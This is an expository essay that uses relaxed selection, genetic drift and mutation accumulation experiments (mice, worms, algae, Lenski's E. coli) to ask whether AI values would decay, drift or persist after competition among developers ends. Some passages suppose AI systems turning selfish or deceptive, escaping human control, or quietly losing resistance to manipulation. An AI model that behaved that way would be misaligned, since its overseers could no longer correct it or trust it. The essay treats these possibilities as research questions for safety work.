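# Relaxed selection and mutation accumulation as a model for AI values after competition ends

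## What happens to a trait when selection stops, and how the idea carries over to AI values

Relaxed selection is the weakening or removal of a source of natural selection that used to maintain a trait. Eyes are under relaxed selection in a lightless cave, as are defences against predators on an island without any. Some traits under relaxed selection have vanished, some have shrunk to a remnant, and some have stayed intact long after they stopped being useful. One cause of these losses is mutation accumulation, the build-up of heritable copying errors that selection no longer removes. Geneticists also use this name for a laboratory method that produces the build-up on purpose.

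AI systems also descend from one another under selection. Developers build new models out of older ones, and companies, users and governments keep some models and abandon others. This competition might one day end. Rival developers could agree to stop racing, a law could limit how many copies of a system may run, or one institution could come to dominate the field. The remaining systems' values, meaning their stable dispositions to favour certain outcomes and conduct, would then lose a source of selection that had helped shape them. Would those values decay, drift or persist? If they would change when left alone, would preventing the change require someone to choose particular values and hold the systems to them?

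### Mutation, selection and drift

An organism passes on its traits by copying its genome, a long sequence of DNA units called bases. The copying is extremely accurate: *Darwinism for the Genomic Age* (Hua and Bromham, 2017) puts the typical error rate at one per billion bases. But genomes are long and cells copy them often, so errors keep occurring. An error that later copies inherit is called a mutation.

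How common a variant becomes depends partly on its fitness, the average number of offspring its carriers leave compared with everyone else. Selection is the change that results from these differences, but a variant can also become more or less common by chance. Suppose one animal in a population of a hundred carries a mutation that has no effect. If a falling branch kills that animal before it breeds, the mutation disappears, but if the animal raises a large litter, the mutation becomes more common. Geneticists call this random change genetic drift. It occurs because each generation is a finite sample of the one before. Given enough time, every variant either dies out or reaches fixation, meaning it replaces all its alternatives.

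The speed of this process without selection follows from two lines of arithmetic. A population of N animals, each with two copies of a gene, holds 2N copies. If each copy mutates with probability u per generation, 2Nu new mutations appear per generation. In the distant future all copies of the gene will descend from just one of the copies alive today, and without selection each copy has the same chance of being that ancestor. So a new mutation reaches fixation with probability 1/(2N), and the rate at which such mutations take over the population is

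2Nu × 1/(2N) = u.

Population size doesn't affect the average rate at which neutral mutations replace the original version of a gene. Suppose each copy of the gene has a one-in-a-million chance of mutating per generation, and each animal carries two copies. A population of a million animals produces an average of two new mutations per generation, each with one chance in two million of spreading to the whole population. A population of a hundred produces an average of one mutation every 5,000 generations, but each has one chance in 200 of spreading. The average rate of replacement is the same in both. *The rights and wrongs of rescaling in population genetics simulations* (Johri, Pouyet and Charlesworth, 2026) gives the expected number of neutral replacements over T generations as uT, where u is the mutation rate, so the number depends only on how accurately the gene is copied and how many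 times it is copied in succession.

Population size comes back in once a mutation affects fitness. Let s be the proportional change in fitness that one copy causes, negative if the mutation does harm. For a population of constant size, the general expression in Hua and Bromham reduces to a fixation probability of

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)).

Selection works well against mutations that lower fitness by more than roughly 1/(2N), where N is the population size, and hardly at all against those with smaller effects. A mutation at that threshold reaches fixation about 31% as often as a harmless one. With a tenth of that effect, the figure is 90%, and with ten times the effect, it is about four in a hundred million. A mutation that reduces its carriers' offspring by 0.1% has almost no chance of taking over a population of 10,000, but it takes over a population of 100 about 81% as often as a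 harmless one.

Selection can relax because the environment stops penalising a change, which brings s towards zero, or because the population shrinks until chance outweighs the penalty. The end of competition among AI systems could relax selection in both ways, if one institution kept only a few lines of models and no longer lost anything when they got worse.

### Telling decay from wandering

A single population that has changed offers little evidence about why it changed. Mutation accumulation experiments address this by letting many lines evolve separately from the same ancestor. *Network Architecture and Mutational Sensitivity of the C. elegans Metabolome* (Johnson, Chandler and colleagues, 2018) describes one such experiment with a small worm. Researchers founded 100 lines from a nearly uniform ancestor and continued each line from one randomly chosen worm per generation, for about 250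 generations. With an effective population size close to one, even mutations that reduced fitness by up to about a quarter accumulated as if they were harmless. The researchers froze some of the ancestral worms at the start, which let them later compare the evolved lines with the original.

Such a comparison gives two measurements. The mutational bias is the change in the average of all the lines, divided by the number of generations, t. The mutational variance, V_M, is the growth in the variance between lines, divided by 2t. The two can differ widely because increases and decreases in the trait cancel in the bias but both add to the variance. The bias is the mutation rate times the average effect of a mutation, whereas the variance depends on the squares of the effects.

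An experimenter can distinguish the three possible outcomes by measuring the lines' average and spread. In decay, the lines shift in the same harmful direction. In wandering, they spread apart while their average stays put. In persistence, the average and the spread both stay roughly where they were. Real data may not fit these outcomes neatly. *Relaxed selection in the wild* (2009), a review of trait loss in natural populations by Lahti, Johnson and colleagues, describes two field studies of plants' sexual function. In wild radishes, the variance grew over nine generations, while the average fell by too little to rule out chance. In trembling aspen, clones of different ages differed in their average but not in their variance.

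Suppose V_M is 0.001 of the environmental variance, which is the variation among genetically identical individuals that comes from their surroundings. After 500 generations, the variance between lines is 2 × 0.001 × 500 = 1, so the lines have spread by about one environmental standard deviation. A bias of 0.01 standard deviations per generation would shift the lines by an average of five standard deviations over the same period. The spread grows with the square root of time, while the shift grows in proportion to time. They are equal at generation 20, when each is 0.2 standard deviations, and after that the shift is larger. A weak bias is therefore easy to mistake for random wandering early on, even though it eventually determines the result.

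The figure of 0.001 is a rule of thumb from the 1950s. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* (Pagel, Gardner and Meade, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 163 estimates from plants and animals, with a median of 0.0022 and a 95% range from 0.00006 to 0.018. At the median, lines take about 230 generations to spread by one standard deviation. They take about 8,300 generations at the low end of the range and about 28 at the high end. The simple formula for the spread gives a slightly high figure when each line has more than a few breeders, because new mutations need time to reach fixation. For fruit-fly lines after 60 generations, the fuller formula in *Spontaneous mutations and the origin and maintenance of quantitative genetic variation* gives about 90 times V_M, while the simple one gives 120.

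Straight-line decay is only a short-run approximation. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* (Lynch, 2018) models a trait that depends on many sites in the genome, each of which either contributes to the trait or does not. Contributing sites lose their function at rate a per generation, and the others gain it at rate b. Mutation alone moves the population towards a resting point where a share b/(a + b) of the sites contribute, at a speed proportional to its distance from that point. If losses are three times as common as gains, the resting point is 25%. A population that selection had held at 90% would fall towards 25%, quickly at first and then more slowly, while one held at 25% would fluctuate randomly without decaying. The size of the fall therefore depends on how far selection had kept the trait from its resting point.

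### What remains when one source of selection goes

The calculations so far assume that selection on the trait has stopped altogether, which is unusual outside the laboratory. Lahti and colleagues treat selection on a trait as the sum of several forces with different strengths and directions. Relaxed selection removes one of these forces, and what the trait does next depends on those that remain. They conclude that "no clear prediction emerges" when an old source of selection disappears, whereas biologists can often predict which way a trait will change when a strong new source appears.

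Its main tool is the fitness surface, a curve that shows fitness at each value of a trait. When selection favors a middling value, the curve has one peak. If all selection on the trait ends, the curve becomes flat, and the trait then changes only through mutation and drift. But the curve may also flatten on just one side. In a place without predators, an animal never needs to flee, so a weaker escape response does no harm, while a stronger one still wastes energy on false alarms. Even unbiased mutation then leads to decline, because selection still acts against mutations that strengthen the response but not against those that weaken it.

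The fitness peak may also stay where it was and become broader, as can happen to courtship displays in polluted water, where females cannot see the males well enough to be choosy. Or the peak may move. Some plants produce seeds without fertilising the egg but still need pollen to form the seed's food store. Because pollen has lost one of its two functions, the best amount to make is now smaller. Lahti and colleagues think mixtures of these changes are common.

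A trait should decay slowly where the fitness curve is flat and rapidly where keeping the trait reduces fitness, as keeping eyes may in cavefish. Decay should be slowest, or absent, where the trait shares its machinery with other traits that are still useful. At the time of the review, nobody had measured these effects on fitness well enough in natural populations to test the predictions. But most studies that looked specifically for selection against useless traits found it, and some traits were lost quickly. Biologists had previously assumed that such traits were neutral and faded gradually.

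Lahti and colleagues describe eight possible fates for a trait under relaxed selection, from full persistence to complete loss. Some bushcrickets now reproduce without mating and no longer need to hear a partner's call, yet they can still hear, perhaps because hearing helps them avoid bats. The flightless steamer-duck uses its wings as oars. The larvae of several marine worms have lost most of their digestive system but keep the beating hairs that once swept food into it, though these hairs now have no known function. Other fates involve no genetic change. Moose that grow up where predators have disappeared are less watchful, but mothers who lose calves to returning wolves quickly become vigilant, so a trait that is no longer visible may still be present.

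### From genomes to model weights

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out how the biological terms might apply to AI. The things that evolve are whole trained models and their lines of descent. Reproduction covers fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data), distillation (training a new model to imitate an older one) and the training of the next generation. Selection occurs because developers are more likely to copy and build on models that succeed in use. Large family trees of this kind already exist. According to *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026), the public repository Hugging Face held more than three million models by 2026, most of them fine-tunes, distillations or blends of a few large originals.

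| In biology | Nearest counterpart in AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | Model weights, plus stored text such as written principles and training data | People can read and edit the text directly |
| Generation | One round of retraining or replacement | Rounds have no natural length |
| Mutation | Unintended change in values during retraining | Developers make most changes on purpose |
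| Selection | Choices by developers, users and markets | The choosers have foresight |
| Population size | Number of separate lines of models | A million copies of one model are a single line |
| Frozen ancestor | Archived model | Developers can put it back into service |

Inheritance with occasional change is easy to document in AI models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, tracks traits such as licence, language and task from parent models to their children. Children often keep the parent's trait but sometimes have a different one. These traits are labels on a model's page, so they are poor evidence about dispositions such as honesty, which are much harder to measure and may be inherited differently.

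Mutation is the hardest term in the table to carry over to AI. *Task Ecologies* counts reinforcement learning from human feedback as mutation, although developers use it to move a model's behaviour in a direction they have chosen. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) also allows for a Lamarckian process, in which later models inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. For studying what happens to values after competition ends, mutation is more usefully defined narrowly, as changes in values that nobody intended and nobody corrected. Experiments are needed to measure the rate and direction of these changes.

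*Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) gives one reason to expect systems to get worse when selection stops. It reports that the better optimised a system already is, the larger the share of changes that make it worse, and that AI architectures fall along the same line as viruses, yeast, fruit flies and humans. One would expect this, because a system close to its best has few ways to improve and many ways to get worse. However, the finding is about how design changes affect performance. It doesn't show whether random changes to a model's training tend to make its values worse or merely different.

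A computer can copy a file almost perfectly, so an archived model does not decay, and a new generation begins only when someone retrains the model. Competition may be one of the main things that make T large in the formula uT, because rivals push each other to release new models quickly. The end of competition could therefore slow the accumulation of errors, but it could also raise the error rate per round of retraining. Copying fidelity is itself a trait that can decline when selection relaxes. Hua and Bromham mention that species in places with little ultraviolet light may have lost some of the genes that repair ultraviolet damage. Similarly, a developer that checks each new model carefully to keep its customers has less reason to do so once they have no alternative.

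Competition is only one of the forces on an AI system's values, and a truce between developers would leave at least three others in place. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies gradient descent, the training procedure that adjusts a model's weights step by step to improve its score on some objective, as the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) emphasises what users demand. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) adds that humans will, at least at first, decide which lines of AI systems receive computing power.

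The fitness surfaces of Lahti and colleagues therefore seem a better guide than the flat surface of the laboratory experiments. A model's willingness to refuse harmful requests is one example. If users still complain about needless refusals but nobody checks any more whether the model refuses when it should, the surface is flat on one side and the trait can only weaken. If refusals also cost the operator money, the peak has moved and the trait should weaken faster. If regulators still test for the trait, though less often, the peak is only broader. The result also depends on which traits competition had favoured, because deception or recklessness would lose support if competition had rewarded them.

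### Whether AI development is natural selection at all

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems and make them selfish. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection requires that individuals vary, that the variation affects survival and reproduction, and that offspring inherit it. Hendrycks argued that AI systems in a competitive market meet all three conditions, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures.

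The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept the premises but reject the conclusion. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), they point out that Lewontin's conditions are a bare minimum, which dog breeding also satisfies. Breeders have mostly selected dogs for meekness and obedience, and a dog that attacks people usually leaves no puppies. In their view, selection produces selfishness when it is blind. AI systems are domesticated in the biologist's sense, since humans control their reproduction. Domestication does not guarantee safety, because the outcome depends on what the breeders want, and some have bred fighting dogs.

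Boudry and Friederich add that AI development also differs from the standard biological case. Companies borrow ideas from each other, which mixes the lines of descent. Engineers make large, deliberate changes, whereas evolution mostly takes small steps. It is also unclear whether a mutation would be a copying error or a change that a designer tries out. Nor does competition have to erode safety. Aviation became much safer in a competitive market because passengers wanted safety and regulators insisted on it. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems escaped human control and copied themselves in competition for resources, selfishness would be the likely result.

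Their case against Hendrycks is persuasive, but it addresses only a prediction about what selection will favour. Drift needs no selection or competition, only imperfect inheritance and a finite number of lines. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) models evolving AI beliefs in a simple setting. When the model included no mutation, drift was the main cause of change, and the starting conditions largely determined the outcome. The simulation also gives a reason not to rely on strong selection to keep values good. With mutation, a fifteenfold increase in selection pressure lowered the average true value of the models' beliefs from −0.058 to −0.083, because selection acted on a signal of alignment that only partly tracked actual alignment.

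Breeders keep their animals near a standard by continuing to choose which ones breed. Developers could limit drift in AI values the same way, by comparing each new model with an archived one and discarding those that have changed. This would be selection without a market, but it requires someone to decide which values count as correct. If developers stopped choosing, the values would not necessarily decay quickly, because some dispositions last a long time even against the wishes of the people in charge. Boudry (2025) remarks in a separate essay, *The Selfish Machine*, that thousands of years of breeding have not removed the instinct for self-preservation from cattle, sheep and pigs, which still kick when someone tries to kill them.

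## Laboratory lines bred almost without selection, and the forecast for humans

Geneticists have run mutation accumulation experiments on flies, worms, plants, algae, bacteria and, most recently, mice. The results are relevant to people because medicine and sanitation have weakened selection in many human populations. Geneticists have argued since 1950 about how much harm this will do.

### How the experiment works

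The founders have to be as genetically similar as possible. For mice, that means using a strain in which siblings have mated for many generations, leaving hardly any genetic variation. Chebib, Jonas and colleagues (2024) explain in *An estimate of fitness reduction from mutation accumulation in a mammal* that if the founders differed genetically, existing variants would become more or less common during the experiment, and these changes would swamp the small effect of new mutations.

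As in the worm experiment described earlier, the experimenter then splits the founders' descendants into many lines and continues each line from one randomly chosen individual or pair. Harmful mutations can build up unless they kill or sterilise their carriers. At the end, the experimenter thaws frozen ancestors or embryos and raises them alongside the evolved lines in the same conditions.

As Plum, Tarkington and Zufall (2022) explain in *Experimental Evolution in Tetrahymena*, researchers can use the lines' average fitness and the variance between lines to estimate how often harmful mutations occur and how much harm each one does. If U harmful mutations arise per generation in each line and each lowers fitness by s, the average falls by Us per generation and the variance grows by Us². Dividing the growth in variance by the fall in the average gives s.

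A 0.2% decline in fitness per generation could come from one mutation every five generations that lowers fitness by 1%, or from one every fifty generations that lowers it by 10%. In the second case, the variance would grow ten times as fast. The difference matters because even weak selection can remove a mutation that lowers fitness by 10%. Real mutations vary widely in their effects, however, and Chebib and colleagues warn that experiments rarely have enough data to separate mutation rate from effect size well.

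### Fifty-five lines of mice

Chebib and colleagues spent about seven years on the first replicated experiment of this kind on a mammal. They began with one brother and sister from a laboratory strain of mice and bred 55 lines from them for 21 generations. Each line had up to three breeding pairs per generation, usually brothers and sisters from one randomly chosen litter. Four lines had died out by generation 18. The researchers weighed the mice at three and six weeks and measured their tails at six weeks. They also counted the pups in each litter and the number still alive at three weeks.

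Early in the experiment, the researchers froze embryos descended from the same two founders. They implanted these embryos in foster mothers when the evolved lines reached generation 16, and bred 20 control lines from the young. They put the control mice on bedding from the evolved lines so that both groups would carry similar microbes. The final comparison covered 2,030 mice from the evolved lines and 1,132 control mice, all born within the same eight months.

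Without the controls, mutations would have appeared to make the mice more fertile, because average litter size grew by 13.5% over the experiment. But the evolved lines' litters were 3.6% smaller than those of control mice living in the same conditions at the same time. Some improvement in the mice's surroundings had raised litter size by more than mutations had lowered it. For tail length, the surroundings made the genetic loss look larger than it was. Tails became 5.0% shorter over the experiment but were only 1.1% shorter than those of the controls.

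Chebib and colleagues report that weight and tail length fell by between 0.04% and 0.3% per generation, with narrow confidence intervals. The 3.6% gap in litter size, spread over 16 generations, is a loss of about 0.22% per generation. The number of surviving young fell by the same proportion, since nearly every pup survived. These two measures are the closest to fitness but also the least certain, with confidence intervals that include zero and extend to a loss of about 0.7% per generation.

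The lines also spread apart. By the researchers' main estimate, the square root of V_M for litter size was about 1.2% of the average litter. Under the simple formula for the spread between lines, 16 generations would produce a standard deviation of about 7% of the average litter, nearly twice the average loss. About three lines in ten would still have had genes for larger litters than their ancestor, so someone who watched a single line could easily have concluded that the end of selection did no harm. The average loss would exceed the standard deviation between lines only after about 60 generations.

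Anyone tracking AI values after competition ended would need a similar control. A model might give fewer harmful answers because its users had changed or other software had begun to filter their requests, even as its own dispositions got worse. Running an archived ancestor with the same users and software would show how much of the change came from the model itself.

### Flies, worms and single cells

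Experiments on other species have produced estimates ranging from no detectable loss to more than 1% per generation. The highest come from early work on fruit flies, which implied that viability fell by at least 1% per generation. Because they had no frozen ancestor, the researchers measured the decline against control chromosomes maintained alongside the others, and critics questioned whether those controls had stayed the same. If the controls had improved, the other flies would have seemed to decline faster than they did. Later experiments on the nematode worm *C. elegans* compared the evolved lines with frozen ancestors and found losses of about 0.1% per generation.

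If fitness falls by 1% per generation, it halves in about 70 generations, while at 0.1% it takes about 700. Neither rate applies directly to AI, because one round of retraining may change a model far more or far less than one generation changes a worm.

Some experiments found no decline. Krasovec, Eyre-Walker and colleagues (2016), in *Fitness Effects of Spontaneous Mutations in Picoeukaryotic Marine Green Algae*, restarted lines of four species from single cells every two weeks. Average growth fell in only one species. That species had gone through 512 generations and the others about 270, so the others may have needed more time. Growth rate may also be a poor measure of damage in these algae, because most of the species divide about once a day in step with the light.

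Fitness can decline even when errors don't mostly push a trait in one direction. *Tetrahymena thermophila*, a single-celled freshwater organism, keeps about 45 copies of each chromosome in the nucleus that runs the cell. This nucleus divides without the machinery that normally shares chromosomes equally, so daughter cells gain or lose copies at random. In *Mutation accumulation in Tetrahymena*, Brito, Guilherme and colleagues (2010) restarted each of 20 lines from a single cell every two days, and all the lines died out within 16 transfers. The researchers reproduced this pattern with a model in which fitness falls whenever the number of copies rises above or falls below the best value.

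In that model, the number of copies changes at random while fitness declines. Some real lines also recovered for a while, which makes sense if random changes sometimes brought the number back towards its best value. An AI system's caution might change in the same way. Too little caution makes a system dangerous and too much makes it useless, so retraining errors that raised and lowered caution equally often would still make most systems worse.

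### Genetic load and Muller's warning

Even strong selection does not remove all harmful mutations, because new ones keep arriving. The resulting loss of average fitness is a population's genetic load. Consider one gene whose copies mutate to a harmful version with probability u per generation. If each harmful copy lowers its carrier's fitness by s, mutation and selection balance when harmful versions make up a share u/s of all copies. Each individual has two copies of the gene, so the average loss of fitness is

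2 × (u/s) × s = 2u.

A mild mutation harms each carrier less than a severe one, but it stays in the population longer and affects more carriers. These effects cancel out, so the total loss of fitness depends only on the mutation rate.

If the effects of different genes multiply together, average fitness is e^(−U), where U is now the number of new harmful mutations per individual per generation. *Mutation load under additive fitness effects* applies this formula to an estimate of U = 2.2 for humans, which gives an average fitness 11% of what it would be without harmful mutations. If selection worked by killing offspring, each woman would need about 18 children to keep the population steady.

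Human populations survive with far fewer births. One explanation is that selection depends on how people compare with each other, not with a person who has no harmful mutations. *The disparity mutagenesis model predicts rescue of living things from catastrophic errors* cites simulations based on this idea, in which humans did not go extinct even with 10 to 100 harmful mutations per person per generation.

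The geneticist Hermann Muller warned about the long-term effects of relaxed selection in *Our load of mutations* (1950). He compared harmful mutations to a company's delivery trucks. A company that buys two trucks a year, each lasting three years, will have six. If the trucks last longer, the fleet grows, even though the company buys them at the same rate. Medicine likewise lets harmful mutations last longer, so they become more common. Muller thought that natural selection would eventually return in full force unless people deliberately controlled who had children. Maxwell notes in *Fitness, Mutational Load, and Eugenics* that this was a proposal for eugenics, although Muller avoided the word.

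If the same arithmetic applied to lines of AI models, stricter screening would remove each error sooner but would not reduce the average damage in the long run. Only more accurate copying would do that, with the exception of a return to an archived model, which would remove many errors at once.

### Lynch's estimate and the evidence from mice

Michael Lynch, whose model of decaying traits appeared earlier, revived Muller's concern in *Mutation and Human Exceptionalism* (2016). A newborn has about 100 new mutations. If 1% of them are harmful and each lowers fitness by 1%, complete relaxation of selection would cost

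100 × 0.01 × 1% = 1% of fitness per generation.

Lynch adds that a less conservative calculation gives a loss of up to 5%. *Fitness Consequences of Advanced Ancestral Age over Three Generations in Humans* supports a figure in this range with another indirect calculation. It estimates that each person has 0.54 new protein-altering mutations, which each reduce fitness by roughly 3% to 6% on average, giving a loss of 1.6% to 3.1% per generation. But that average depends heavily on strongly harmful mutations, whose frequency is hard to estimate.

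Partial relaxation would have much slower effects. Suppose a mutation used to lower fitness by 1%, and medicine reduces that to 0.1%. The mutation eventually becomes ten times as common, but it takes about 700 generations to get halfway there, which Maxwell puts at roughly 14,000 years.

Lynch gives two reasons why these numbers could understate the problem. First, selection also acts through differences in how many children people have, so it weakens if most families have two. When experimenters made family sizes equal in fruit flies, fitness fell by 0.2% to 2% per generation. Second, the mutation rate could rise, because hundreds of genes affect how accurately cells copy and repair DNA, and selection on those genes would relax too. *Does Mutation Rate Depend on Itself?* mentions that people in better physical condition might accumulate fewer harmful mutations, which would work in the opposite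 direction.

Lynch drew more direct evidence from a strain of mice with a mutation rate about 6.7 times that of humans. The number of offspring per mating fell by 3.35% per generation, which would correspond to about 0.5% in humans. Maxwell points out that the experiment isn't a clean test of relaxed selection because it also raised the mutation rate. Chebib and colleagues later used mice with a normal mutation rate. They observed a loss of 0.22% per generation and scaled it up for the higher human mutation rate, which gave about 0.38% per generation, or roughly 3% over 200 years.

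Chebib and colleagues think the real human figure is substantially lower, for four reasons:

- Inbreeding exposes recessive mutations, which do most of their harm when an individual inherits two copies. In a population that does not inbreed, the loss could be as little as half as large.
- Natural selection still acts on people, for example through differences in family size.
- Much of the damage comes from mutations with large effects, which even weak selection removes quickly.
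- This strain of mice has unusually active pieces of DNA that copy themselves into new places in the genome, causing extra mutations.

They conclude that a decline in human fitness is unlikely to be observable in the near future. But their experiment does not rule out Lynch's lower estimate. If the real loss in mice were 0.7% per generation, at the edge of the confidence interval, the same scaling would give about 1.2% in humans. The mouse results are much harder to reconcile with a 5% loss. The remaining disagreement is mainly about how far selection on people has relaxed, since Lynch's 1% assumes it has stopped completely.

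Other critics objected to the argument itself. In *Taking Exception to Human Eugenics*, Roth and Wakeley were concerned that Lynch, who had not recommended eugenics, had reopened the subject without clearly treating it as a cautionary tale. Maxwell objects that fitness depends on the environment. Type 1 diabetes once usually killed people before they could have children, but people with good treatment now have nearly as many children as anyone else. In a society with such treatment, genes that contribute to diabetes can become more common without lowering fitness. Maxwell adds that a 1% loss of fitness doesn't mean a 1% loss of strength or intelligence.

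### Damage that easy conditions hide

Maxwell's objection holds as long as the protection continues. Lynch describes the effects of mutations under completely relaxed selection as hidden, and Chebib and colleagues note that the loss would appear if the environment later got worse and selection returned. A society that lost its supply of insulin would again face the full harm of diabetes, and by then more people might have the disease.

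In the experiment on marine algae, Krasovec and colleagues exposed 24 lines from the three species whose growth had not declined to two herbicides and four unusual levels of salt. Every line differed significantly from the controls in at least one of these conditions, so the lines had changed during the experiment even though their growth under normal conditions had not declined.

Not all the hidden changes were harmful. In at least one herbicide, 12 of the 24 lines grew worse than the controls, but five grew better. When the researchers changed the salt level, the lines of one species did consistently worse, while almost all the lines of another did better under stress. In the third species, the significant differences were split about evenly between better and worse. In other experiments, harsh conditions sometimes increased the harm from mutations and sometimes reduced it. The experiments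 support the conclusion that performance in easy conditions is a poor guide to performance in hard ones.

Mutations can be hidden even more completely in *Tetrahymena*. It has one nucleus that runs the cell and a second that stores genes for sexual reproduction and stays inactive while the cell reproduces asexually. Plum and colleagues describe an experiment in which mutations built up in the inactive nucleus without affecting the cells. When the researchers used a special cross to make the cells express these genes, fitness declined.

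An AI system's values could change in a similar way. Suppose that during competition people constantly tried to manipulate models, and developers dropped the models that gave in. After competition ended, a line of models might lose its resistance to manipulation without any change in its everyday behaviour. The loss would show only when someone tried to manipulate the models again, so tests of everyday behaviour would not be enough to establish that their values had persisted.

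### How little selection is enough

Experimenters find it hard to exclude selection. With bacteria, they usually let one cell grow into a colony of about a hundred million, then pick a cell from it at random to start the next. But the cells compete while the colony grows, and those that divide faster become more common. *Selection in a growing colony biases results of mutation accumulation experiments* (Mahilkar, Raj and colleagues, 2022) reports on 22 lines of *E. coli*. Their average growth rate fell, but ten lines were growing faster than their ancestor after 40 transfers, and seven still were after 80. In the paper's simulations, growth within one colony raised the ratio of cells with beneficial mutations to cells with harmful ones by about 20%.

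Small increases in population size can also greatly reduce the loss of fitness. When Brito and colleagues passed on 1,000 *Tetrahymena* cells at a time, none of the 20 lines died out and fitness did not detectably fall. They transferred these cells every day instead of every two days, so population size wasn't the only difference, but their model also predicted no extinctions with larger transfers. In *C. elegans*, the loss of fitness almost disappeared in populations of just ten worms.

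The formula for fixation probability helps explain the worm result. A mutation that lowers fitness by 10% takes over a population of one about 90% as often as a neutral mutation does, but a population of ten only about 8% as often. For a mutation that lowers fitness by 1%, the figure falls only from 99% to 82%. Selection in a population of ten can therefore prevent most of the decline in fitness only if mutations with large effects cause most of it. Chebib and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the worm experiments.

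If a developer kept comparing new models with an archived one and discarding any whose values had changed, this light selection might likewise protect AI values against large errors. But if retraining eroded values through many slight changes, each too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between versions, the check would miss most of the erosion.

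## Lenski's bacteria and the abilities they stopped using

The mouse and worm experiments weakened selection on almost every trait at once. But AI systems without rivals would probably still have work to do, and developers would still keep the models that did it well. Lenski's experiment is a closer parallel, because his bacteria kept competing for one food but no longer encountered most others.

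Richard Lenski began the Long-Term Evolution Experiment in 1988 with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, all from nearly identical ancestors. Each population lives in a flask where glucose is the only food the ancestors could use. Every day, a researcher moves 1% of the cells to a fresh flask, where they multiply a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations. Researchers freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them. According to the experiment's *LTEE Updates* (2025), the bacteria had reached 82,500 generations by November 2025.

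Selection for growth on glucose never stopped. By generation 50,000, the bacteria were about 70% fitter in their flasks than their ancestors, as Grant, Maddamsetti and Lenski (2021) report in *Maintenance of Metabolic Plasticity Despite Relaxed Selection in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*. But the ability to live on foods missing from the flasks, or to grow without oxygen, no longer gave them any direct advantage.

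### Trade-offs, accumulation and a test

Two processes can destroy an unused ability. In a trade-off, the mutations that destroy it help the bacteria grow on glucose, for example by stopping them from making proteins they don't need. In mutation accumulation, the damaging mutations don't affect growth on glucose.

Trade-offs should cause losses early, while the bacteria are adapting fastest, and should often cause the same losses in separate populations. Mutation accumulation should cause losses more slowly and less regularly. *The Origins of Specialization* (Cooper 2014) estimates the ancestor's mutation rate at about one per thousand genome copies. Even if every mutation were neutral, only about 20 mutations would become fixed in 20,000 generations (uT, the mutation rate times the number of generations), in a genome of more than 4,000 genes.

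Six of the twelve populations eventually developed faults in their DNA repair and became mutators, with mutation rates about 100 times higher. Their fitness on glucose rose only a few per cent faster than the others', so they should have made about the same number of trade-offs. If mutators lose many more unused abilities than normal populations, mutation accumulation is the likely cause.

Vaughn Cooper and Lenski applied this test in 2000, using samples from the first 20,000 generations. They put the bacteria on plates with 95 different foods and measured respiration with a dye. Many populations had lost the same functions, often early in the experiment. The mutators had lost slightly more functions than the others, but the difference could have been due to chance. Cooper and Lenski concluded that trade-offs were the main cause.

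### How a different measure reversed the result

In *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, Leiby and Marx (2014) repeated the respiration tests and again found losses almost everywhere. But the tests also showed a decline on glucose, the food on which the bacteria had improved most. They also failed to detect that one population had evolved the ability to eat citrate, a chemical in the flasks that its ancestors could not use.

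Leiby and Marx therefore measured how fast the bacteria grew on each food, in shaken cultures like those of the main experiment. In 156 of 702 combinations of strain and food, the bacteria respired but did not grow. Even after the researchers excluded such contradictions, respiration explained only 18% of the variation in growth rate. The evolved bacteria had probably become worse at reacting with the dye, which made them seem to have lost many abilities at once.

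The growth measurements showed a different history. They recorded 165 gains over the ancestor and 99 losses at generation 20,000, but 119 gains and 167 losses at generation 50,000. Leiby and Marx give separate counts for the mutators at generation 20,000 and for the normal populations at generation 50,000. The counts for the other group at each date can be found by subtraction.

| Generation | Populations | Faster growth than ancestor | Slower or no growth | Share of losses |
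|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Normal | 118 | 58 | 33% |
| 20,000 | Mutator | 47 | 41 | 47% |
| 50,000 | Normal | 80 | 52 | 39% |
| 50,000 | Mutator | 39 | 115 | 75% |

After 50,000 generations, populations with normal repair still grew faster than their ancestor on more than half of the foods tested. This is more surprising because Leiby and Marx had mostly chosen foods on which the respiration tests had shown losses. The normal populations' share of losses rose slightly, but the rise is hard to interpret because two populations became mutators between the two dates and so moved from the normal group to the mutator group.

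Five of the seven mutator strains had become worse at growing on nearly every alternative food. One of the two exceptions lives partly on the remains of dead cells, so it still needs to digest a variety of foods. Leiby and Marx suggest that the other avoided the decline because its DNA repair failed late. This explanation is doubtful, because the population that eats citrate became a mutator even later and still declined on most foods.

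A second experiment also supported mutation accumulation. Random mutations often make proteins less stable, and cooler conditions can keep an unstable protein working. When Leiby and Marx lowered the temperature from 37°C to 30°C, the mutators' growth relative to the ancestor improved in 98 cases and worsened in 37. In the normal populations, it improved in 56 cases and worsened in 57. Cooling also restored growth in 35 of the 61 cases where mutators had stopped growing on a food, which means many of these abilities had become fragile before they disappeared.

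Some losses were still trade-offs. All twelve populations lost the ability to use the sugar ribose early on, and most lost the ability to use maltose through mutations that help on glucose. Mutation accumulation should also have reduced growth more on foods that require more genes of their own, since those genes offer more targets for mutation, but growth on these foods had not declined further than on others. Cooper accepted that both processes were at work, and that the mutators' losses came from an absence of selection.

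Tests of AI values could go wrong in the way the respiration tests did. Suppose researchers gave successive models the same multiple-choice questionnaire about honesty, and newer models did worse only because their training had made the format unfamiliar. Every line of models would seem to be getting less honest. To guard against this, researchers could include a trait that other evidence shows has improved, as glucose growth had in the bacteria. If the questionnaire shows that trait declining too, the questionnaire is probably at fault. Researchers could also observe what the models do when honesty matters.

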